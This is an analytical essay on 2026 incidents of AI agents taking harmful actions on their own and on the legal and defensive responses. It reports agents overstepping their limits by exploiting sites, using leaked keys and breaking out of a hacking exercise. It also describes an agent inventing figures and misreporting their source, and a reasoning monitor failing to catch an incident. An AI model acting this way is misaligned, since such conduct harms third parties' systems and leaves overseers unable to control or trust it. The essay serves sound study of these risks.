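In July Anthropic called these events closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after experiments on the transcripts. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

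Researchers took the results Mythos 5 had received from each of its actions and showed them to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the original model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. The researchers then reran the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It gave up that route to publication only when a message stated outright that the host was live and not a replica.

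A reminder of the exercise's limits worked in 90% of reruns when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The model's recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did. This may be more useful to know than whether the model "really believed" in the simulation, because developers can respond by repeating limits throughout a long task.

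The revision is also a reason for caution about traces in general. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The internal model probably stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns, even though its decision to stop had looked like good judgement.

Anthropic regards the incidents as severe cases of faults it had seen before, not a new kind of misalignment. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

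### Agents that were only fetching data

Hacking tests are poor evidence of how agents behave in everyday work, because an agent told to hack something already has permission for much of what it does. The research laboratory Transluce found more surprising cases in public records of web activity. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents given ordinary data-retrieval tasks tried three times between 25 May and 21 June to exploit weaknesses in sites that did not provide the data they were looking for. The targets were a university's digital library, an American statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

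In the Australian case, a security service blocked the agent from downloading a dataset. Minutes later the agent was probing the site for a flaw, and it eventually took the same file, which was public, from a server the institute used for testing. None of the attempted exploits worked. Transluce linked two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing, which is good circumstantial evidence but weaker than a company's own logs.

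OpenAI has disclosed a similar case. In May, an internal model was asked for county earnings data. When it failed to get the data, it signed up for disposable email addresses, found someone's leaked access key and logged in with it. When that failed too, it made up nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff told Fortune (2026) that agents had also used exposed keys to take figures from an FBI crime statistics site. Those figures were also public. All these cases caused little harm, but the agents broke the rules for little reason, and millions of people give agents tasks of this kind.

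The only case involving an agent in ordinary public use is also the one where it is least certain that the agent acted on its own. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent's account then published a blog post attacking him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate their own agents, and its anonymous operator later came forward. Shambaugh could see the post but not the instructions behind it. The operator might have ordered the attack, which would make it ordinary harassment using a new writing tool. The operator might also have given the agent a quarrelsome personality and left it alone, or might not have known what it was doing.

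### Knowing who acted and knowing why

Lemieux and Abouzeid built their study around this difference. They collected 18 incidents documented between February and September 2026, leaving out cases in which a person had directed the misuse. They rated each incident on its setting, the independence of the source, their confidence that an agent acted by itself, and their confidence in the stated reason. Each author coded the incidents separately before they settled disagreements.

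| Incident | Confidence that an agent acted | Confidence in the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | High | Medium, contested |
| Anthropic's four incidents | High | Medium, revised |
| AISI's test | High | Medium |
| Probing of data providers | High to medium | Medium |
| Leaked key and invented figures | High | Low |
| Post about the matplotlib maintainer | Low | Low |

Their full table has 16 rows because it groups some related incidents. Thirteen rows get a high rating for who acted, but only one gets a high rating for why. That row covers a set of economic experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices up, and researchers could rerun those experiments with one condition changed. For most of the other incidents, researchers have only a record of what happened and the model's own account of it.

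The autonomy view's basic claim, that agents can take harmful action nobody chose, needs only the first kind of evidence, which is strong. Predicting what agents will do next requires the second kind. If the main cause was impossible tasks, testers can remove them or let agents stop without penalty. If training has taught models to get round any obstacle, the behaviour should turn up in ordinary work too, and Transluce's cases suggest it does. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe systems grew more common during a training run that fed into the Hugging Face model, and that the training rewarded them. That supports the second explanation, though the two causes could easily work together.

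### Familiar acts without a human plan

Very little of this is new by the removal test. Intruders have long used credentials that people left online, and the AISI agent's campaign has a close human precedent. Before 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, while other accounts that were probably fake pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then hid a back door in the tool.

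The agents weren't especially stealthy either. They made more than 17,000 separate moves against Hugging Face. ThePrint compared this to kicking in the front door in daylight. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security basics still decided the outcome. OpenAI's later tests give his argument some support. Its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, and its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

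Yet ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the incident the first autonomous agent cyberattack and an unprecedented event. The offender test gives his claim some support, because no person picked Hugging Face, wanted its data or knew the attack was going on. Even the Morris worm used only routes its author had written into it.

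Experienced security testers would probably have predicted most of the methods, but not the choice of victim. The agents chose it because of a false belief about a grader, which hundreds of them had picked up from a paper and from one another. A defender can usually ask what an attacker stands to gain, but these agents actually stood to gain nothing.

Coordination is the other new element, and the evidence for it comes from one case. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached goals none of them could have reached alone, even with much more time, but they had no comparison group of isolated agents. Still, the record shows one agent finding the credentials, another gaining control of a server, and hundreds of others building on both, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. Large groups of human hackers have cooperated before, but somebody had to recruit them, and they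 knew they were joining a group.

Theories of human crime describe some of this behavior well. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal will invent illegitimate routes when the legitimate ones are blocked. Lemieux and Abouzeid repeatedly find the same sequence in the incidents, though they accept that ordinary accounts of reward hacking explain much of it equally well. Theories that depend on emotion or personal ties fit AI agents poorly. One prominent theory holds that offenders are impulsive and short-sighted, whereas the agents in Anthropic's incidents each worked at their tasks for 10 to 34 hours.

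### The cases nobody has seen

Lemieux and Abouzeid could study only incidents that people had noticed and published. Their collection contains no cases in which an agent faced the same situation and behaved well, so it cannot show how common such incidents are. Of the main sources, only AISI's report gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and those runs took place under conditions that ordinary users never encounter.

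There are certainly more incidents than have been made public. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four cases. Its second covered 481 million and found no others as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic, but it doesn't give a usable rate of incidents, because the first stage flagged only 2% of the transcripts for closer review. In two of the cases OpenAI disclosed, the monitors had been checking only a fifth of the samples. In September, outsiders reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then searched for other sites and kept finding more, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

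Selective reporting can also make agents look stranger than they are. A company is more likely to investigate and report an attack by 700 agents than a thousand dull cases in which an agent used a password it shouldn't have. If most cases are dull, the typical unsanctioned action may be much closer to the gym agent's queue-jumping than to the attack on Hugging Face.

Newer models seem to misbehave less. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, published by Help Net Security in November 2026, reports results from a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its limits in 3.1% of scenarios,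 compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

In the rebuilt exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

Recognising a test could bias the result in either direction. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would at work because it is being graded, in which case the 30% figure understates the danger. But it may also take risks that it would avoid on a live system, because its actions in a test have no real consequences. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need records of what the newer models do in ordinary use, including the many occasions when they find a stray password and don't use it.

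## Who is responsible when the agent chose the means

The two parts of the offender test, human intent and human choice of means, can come apart, so there are four kinds of case.

| | A person chose the means | An agent chose the means |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | Navinder Sarao's false orders in the 2010 flash crash | The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 |
| Harmless aim | Other firms' trading programs in the same crash | The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 |

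Sarao spoofed the market with a program that placed large orders he meant to cancel. Most of the firms whose programs reacted to the falling market wanted only ordinary profits. All these programs followed rules that people had written. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) explains that the law could therefore judge the owners by what their programs did.

The espionage case fits its category only roughly, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude worked out most of the methods in between. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to hack the programs in their test, but nobody had told them "to leave the building", as KQED put it, and attack outside systems.

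Nearly all the evidence of strange behaviour comes from agents given harmless tasks, such as passing a test or fetching public data. It is uncertain whether agents working for criminals would behave the same way.

### Whether criminals' agents would stray too

A criminal can run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, much as the testers in July switched theirs off. OpenAI's models behaved far better under ChatGPT's normal controls, so a criminal who runs a model without such controls may recreate the conditions of the tests. An agent sent into a well-defended network will also often face a task it cannot complete, as many agents in the 2026 incidents did. An extortionist has little reason to care if the agent breaks into three unrelated companies along the way.

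Criminals want tools that follow instructions. An agent that deletes a victim's files destroys what the victim would have paid to recover, and one that enters a government network by mistake attracts police attention. Criminals who lose money this way have a reason to switch to more reliable agents.

That pressure may be weak, because a failed attack costs so little. Suppose each run of an agent costs $50 and one run in 50 ends in a $20,000 ransom, an average of $400 per run. If the agent wrecks the data in a quarter of the successful attacks and those victims pay nothing, the average is still $300. The extortionist would prefer a better agent but can still profit from this one, and the victims suffer most of the harm from its faults. Someone who wants only to cause damage would have even less reason to replace it.

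*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers an agent that exceeds a criminal's orders but gives no real example. JadePuffer's botched extortion may be an example, but outsiders have not seen the agent's instructions. Such cases will be hard to document because criminals don't publish their logs. The most likely source of evidence is an AI company whose hosted model a criminal used, since its records could contain both the orders and the agent's actions.

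### Crimes that require a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. American computer crime law, quoted in *Operational Agency* (2026), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" or knowingly transmits harmful code. Without such a requirement, someone who reached a private system through a mistyped address could be a criminal.

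If a person sends an agent to break into a computer, the intent is clear even if the agent picks the method. The law can hold that person responsible for some results they didn't intend. In 1991 a US appeal court upheld Robert Morris's conviction although he had not meant his worm to crash computers. The law at the time required intent only for the unauthorised access. On that reasoning, an extortionist could not escape a charge of unlawful access by saying the agent erased more than they intended.

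*The AI Criminal Mastermind* recounts an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murdering the child, although his wife had handed over the apple and he had been trying to poison her. She was an "innocent agent", someone who carries out another person's crime without knowing it. An AI agent is not a person, but a criminal whose agent attacked the wrong company would likewise have a poor excuse.

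The user's liability is less certain if the agent commits an unrelated crime. Suppose an extortionist's agent runs short of money for computing and starts stealing from a charity. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that the user would not be liable for a crime they neither intended nor foresaw. Prosecutors could still charge the extortion, so the gap in liability for the theft may matter more to the charity than to the extortionist.

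The problem is larger when the user's aim was lawful. Nerantzi and Sartor call it a "hard AI crime" when an autonomous agent intentionally does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. In their example, a firm tells a trading agent to maximise profit, and the agent discovers that spoofing is profitable. Placing and cancelling orders is legal in itself, and becomes the crime of spoofing only if the trader planned the cancellation from the start. If no human had that intent, prosecutors have trouble showing that there was a crime, as well as finding someone to charge.

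An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face is a more obvious wrong, but prosecutors would still have to identify a person who intended it. Charging the company may not avoid this problem. According to *Operational Agency*, corporate criminal liability usually depends on attributing a guilty employee's state of mind to the company, and no OpenAI employee is known to have wanted the attack. Campedelli calls the difficulty of tracing such harm to a user, owner or programmer a "liability gap".

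Nerantzi and Sartor think some agents can form intentions in the technical legal sense, because an agent may choose a harmful act as a means to its goal. They still reject convicting the agent, because criminal law also requires the capacity to respond to moral reasons, a capacity young children also lack. They had in mind trading agents that only maximise a number. The Hugging Face agent that refused to join the attack because it was "clearly unethical" fits that description less well, though writing a moral reason is weak evidence that an agent can deserve blame.

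### Responsibility without intent

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen, even if it never intended that harm. Nerantzi and Sartor discuss extending this idea to "foreseeable unforeseeability", under which a company that deploys an agent it knows to be unpredictable could be at fault for whatever the agent does. But every useful agent is somewhat unpredictable, so courts would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution might then owe nothing, even if its agent caused serious harm.

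Product liability concerns defects in a product, so victims often don't have to prove that its maker was careless. Florida's suit against OpenAI over harms from ChatGPT includes two product liability counts and two for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Product liability suits an agent that a customer has bought, but it fits the July attack poorly because most of those agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not sold. It is also harder to apply if a user has altered the product, for example by retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing requests.

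Legislators can also impose duties on the people who run agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for users who ignore commonly known risks, and a separate offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. Its main example is a user who tells an agent "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has hired people and started a pyramid scheme. Under present law the user may have committed no crime by then, though a user who lets the scheme continue would be doing so knowingly. Strict liability would cover the earlier weeks too, but it could also punish someone who gave a foolish instruction in good faith.

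Lemieux and Abouzeid divide the duty to prevent harm among developers, testing partners, operators and the platforms that agents use. They keep this duty separate from blame and legal liability, which is useful because the party best placed to prevent an attack may have done nothing wrong. For example, a software registry could block a malicious package that somebody else's agent uploaded.

Nerantzi and Sartor's own proposal is to deter the agent itself by making it count legal penalties as costs. Suppose a trading agent can gain 10 units by manipulating the market, with a 20% chance of detection, which would cost it 2 units in lost reputation. Manipulation is worth 9.6 units on average, while honest trading is worth 2, so the agent cheats. A penalty of 100 units for detected manipulation changes the average to

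0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4.

The agent then trades honestly. A penalty of 10 units, equal to the gain, would not be enough, because manipulation would still be worth 7.6 units. With these figures, the penalty has to exceed 38 units. The agent's estimate of the chance of detection matters as much as the penalty. If the agent put that chance at 5%, manipulation would be worth 4.9 units even with a penalty of 100, and the agent would cheat again.

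This proposal works best for an agent that adds up gains and losses on a single scale, because an engineer can include a fine in the total. An agent built on a language model has no such total. It can read about a penalty and ignore it, as the agents in July ignored limits they had written down. Training can penalise bad behaviour, but Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalising what models wrote in their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Somebody also has to build the deterrent into the agent, which a trading firm might do if the law required it but a fraudster wouldn't.

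### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. He accused them of unfair business practices and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, but not of the crime of hacking. The state therefore does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

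California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests.

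Although hardly anyone would have predicted the choice of victim, a court might require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as negligence law usually does. Someone who leaves a lion's cage open can be negligent without knowing whom it will bite. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that agents would attack Hugging Face over a nonexistent grader, but an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in May. That early warning is therefore stronger evidence for the state than the strange motive is for the defence.

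Bonta also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap between those figures supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public. But unless many of the incidents happened before July, the total doesn't support the claim that the harm was foreseeable, because later incidents cannot show what the company should have known then.

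The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had received a misleading promise, each would owe $2.5 billion. How well the penalty deters therefore depends heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring.

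Four advocacy groups make a broader claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and cite, among other incidents, an agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. This argument is close to foreseeable unforeseeability. It would be harder to limit than California's, because OpenAI could answer California by fixing its tests, while a company could answer the groups only by finding a reliable way to control its systems or by stopping development.

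### The case for using existing law

Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". That wording reflects a wider view that existing law is adequate once courts hold the people or company behind an agent responsible for its conduct. Courts already make factory owners pay for explosions nobody wanted and employers for accidents their drivers cause at work. On this view, an agent's unusual choice of means is a reason to hold its operator to a high standard of care, and the law needs no new category of offender.

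Some legal scholars think the law must change further. *Future Crime* (Do and Selvadurai, 2025) argues that legislators often write cybercrime laws around particular technologies, which then go out of date. *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (Fiorinelli and Zucca, 2025) finds that neither European cybercrime legislation nor the EU's AI Act directly addresses criminal misuse of generative AI. It examines new offences and legal duties for AI providers as remedies.

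A law can cover the use of AI without mentioning it, and legislators can close gaps, as they did for tricking cash machines. The larger gap for agents is in criminal law, where punishment normally depends on someone's state of mind. An agent's choice of means matters less in civil cases, because courts can order compensation without finding intent.

Compensation also requires somebody who can pay. The advocacy groups quote Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Making a company liable for such a disaster might make it more careful, but the victims would still go largely uncompensated.

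### Agents that hold their own money

The argument from existing law also assumes that a court can find the responsible person and order them to stop the harm. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that an agent with its own cryptocurrency might make both assumptions false. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but generally no single company or government can do either with cryptocurrency, because its records are copied across many computers. Agents can also publish smart contracts, which are programs on the same network that hold money and pay it out automatically. In most cases nobody, including the author, can alter or delete a smart contract once it is published.

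In Marino and Juels' example, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract keeps taking victims' money even if the owner wants it stopped. Payments carry coded addresses instead of names, so police may struggle to find the owner or even tell whether a person or an agent is behind the scheme. The agent might also run on a network of computers that no single operator controls.

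Small incidents have already shown parts of this. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send someone a $100 tip and instead sent tokens worth $450,000, a payment no bank could reverse. During training, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to make money. Neither incident shows an agent that people tried and failed to shut down.

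Marino and Juels acknowledge that some controls remain. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify their customers, and the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze funds. An agent could avoid these controls by using lax exchanges or services that mix many people's payments. But it also needs a computer to run on, so to escape every control it would need an open-weight model, computing that no single provider could withdraw, and enough income to keep paying for that computing.

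People already publish fraudulent smart contracts, which run without AI. An AI agent differs because it could keep publishing new ones even after its owner had been arrested and punished, whereas a human fraudster in prison would usually have to stop.

Marino and Juels suggest putting kill switches in any contract an agent publishes. That could help the careless owner in their example, but a criminal would leave the switch out.

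## Whether defences built for older software crime still work

Courts usually act after the harm is done, so most people depend on the protections that prevent or limit it. Governments should strengthen those protections if they still work against AI-enabled crime, but have a better case for restricting the technology itself if the protections fail.

The journalist Derek Thompson debated this choice with Kapoor and Narayanan. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their essay on AI as a normal technology and agreed that growth and employment still looked normal, but he disagreed about the dangers. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued that AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, so earlier technologies are a poor guide. Thompson wrote that an abnormal technology "compels the government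 to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous, and concluded that AI is abnormal. He did not specify which restrictions he wanted.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever tool caused it, costs less than a ban and lasts longer. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but it was possible because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, and rivals can match the best models within months. To enforce a ban, governments would have to license new models and control open-weight ones, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. They also note that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations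 reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, if these give defenders time to prepare. That narrows the dispute to what a delay can achieve and who pays for the preparation. They say resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but schools, hospitals and volunteer programmers would bear much of the cost, which the essay does not estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has been bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires.

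### Worms and bug-finding tools

Internet worms are one of two precedents used to argue for resilience. They were a new class of attack and caused billions of dollars in damage, yet governments did not restrict computers or internet access in response. Software companies made browsers and operating systems safer, tested code automatically, improved their patching and paid outsiders to report flaws.

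The other precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs lead to each possible path through a program. These tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to the systems they tested, and that the security industry paid for much of the tools' development.

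This second precedent fits finding flaws better than exploiting them. A fuzzer usually produces a crash, which a skilled person then has to turn into an attack. An AI agent can also do some of that work, so it may help attackers in a way that fuzzers did not.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a brief period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They say AI might upset it again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. But "brief" understates how long some organisations stay exposed, because a defence protects only those that adopt it, as the TalkTalk break-in showed.

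### What a head start is worth

Project Glasswing is a practical test of using a delay to help defenders. Through it, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026. The best results came from large software makers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of the model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded the totals shown on Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

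| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Remaining flaws | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some of the backlog is recent, and maintainers expect to have some time. Anthropic explains that, by convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

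Outsiders disagree about what the totals mean. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and says attackers are known to have exploited two of the flaws credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of this criticism rests on a misreading of the data, and that outsiders cannot see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about the other models, restricting Mythos gave defenders even less time than Anthropic supposed.

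Open-weight models limit that time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

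If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, people could download something comparable by October or November 2026. By then, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the disclosed open-source flaws. Six months was plenty of time for Mozilla to protect its users, so Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in concluding that restriction no longer matters. But the same delay helps much less when a project has two volunteers and no budget.

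Developers of open-weight models can also delay access, but only once, before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners before releasing it. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks in a safety evaluation reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers who use such models still face the protections around the target.

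### Patching

The most serious recent test of patching involved PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026). Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team said it independently found that flaw and a second one some weeks later. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

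Calif used only generally available models, and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. So keeping the strongest models from the public would not have stopped a criminal with similar expertise from finding this flaw. The second discovery also shows that a finder may have little time before someone else finds the same flaw.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, four days before the patches came out, although CBS News reported that researchers had found it before hackers could exploit it. British and European cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world did so.

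The feared wave of break-ins did not follow immediately. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. Four days later there was still no publicly known breach of a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful intrusions on decoy servers, which he had set up to make the attack easier. Some victims may not have noticed or reported a breach. Attacks could also continue for months because many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

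Patching still works against AI-enabled attacks, since an installed patch closes the flaw to people and AI agents alike, but AI makes delays in patching more dangerous. The danger is greatest between the publication of a fix and its installation, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers have long studied patches this way, but the low price makes more flaws worth exploiting.

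Patching faster shortens that period but has its own risks. On 17 November 2026 an internal network that carries classified information went down at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said systems had failed to restart after patching that followed the PHP alert. The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since organisations often install patches during maintenance.

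Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said the outage did not stem from AI.

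Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a less reassuring report that bank executives and the NSA privately blamed US outages on rushed patches for flaws found by AI. The report relies on three anonymous sources, and nobody has confirmed it. Even if it is true, the outages could have been separate accidents in organisations under the same pressure.

Microsoft's monthly updates show that pressure. According to Stanciuc, the October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one failure is then about 16% with 170 fixes and about 75% with 1,400. A company can reduce the risk by testing patches for longer, but it leaves known flaws open while it tests.

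### Code review

Open-source maintainers check the code that strangers contribute. This can still work, as it did when a maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code during AISI's test. Maintainers also have to check reports of flaws, which AI has made much easier to produce than to assess.

VulnCheck says maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. If each took two hours to assess, the rejected reports took up 38 hours, about a working week. In its May report, quoted on longform.social, Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

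Maintainers can cope better if somebody else filters the reports first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 16 per project. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which security engineers also help write and test the patches.

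AI strains code review by using up reviewers' time. An attacker could exploit this by submitting harmful code while a maintainer is busy with dozens of false alarms. More reviewers would help, as would requiring anyone who reports a flaw to supply a tested fix. But many small projects have no funding for reviewers, and the requirement might turn away a volunteer who has noticed a real problem.

### Payment checks

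Cashing out is still a bottleneck for fraudsters, and AI threatens the identity check when they open an account more than it threatens later checks. If a company opens accounts based on a photographed document and a short video, convincing fakes may get through. But an account that opened last week and has received money from 20 strangers still looks suspicious.

A check that is as accurate as before can also let more fraud through if there are more attempts. Suppose a bank stops 95% of fraudulent payments. If AI helps fraudsters increase their attempts from 1,000 to 10,000, the number that succeed rises from 50 to 500.

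Banks have always found it hard to stop payments that victims make themselves, because the request comes from the real customer on the customer's own phone. One remedy is to hold a large first payment to a new recipient for a day, so that the customer can reconsider or ask a relative. An AI agent can't shorten the delay, but it can keep reassuring the victim all night at almost no cost, whereas a scam compound would need a night shift. This weakens payment checks, which also offer much less protection once a victim has moved the money into cryptocurrency.

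### Voice and video as proof of identity

Because of AI, voice or video alone no longer proves someone's identity. A familiar voice used to be good evidence because few people could imitate it in a live conversation, but some scammers on the criminal forums were already using cloned voices.

People can still check identity even when a face on a video call may be faked. If a company accountant gets a video call in which her manager asks for an urgent transfer, she can hang up and ring the manager on a number the company already has. A fraudster would then need control of the manager's phone as well as a copy of the manager's face. Careful companies made such calls before AI, but more people now need to make them. The habit will be hardest to establish in families, because it feels unkind to ask a frightened grandson to prove who he is.

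### Screening of synthetic DNA orders

A supplier that screens orders for synthetic DNA compares the ordered sequences with known dangerous ones and can also check who the customer is. A chatbot's advice doesn't change whether a given sequence matches, though AI could help a buyer produce convincing paperwork. The larger gap, which existed before AI, is that a buyer may find a supplier that doesn't screen at all.

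More seriously, AI could help someone design a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Matching fails against newly generated abuse images for the same reason. But the designer of a new sequence couldn't tell whether it works just by looking at it, as with an image, and would have to make and test it, which takes materials and laboratory skill. For now, AI seems more likely to make screening harder than to defeat it, though there is far less experience to go on than with patches or payments.

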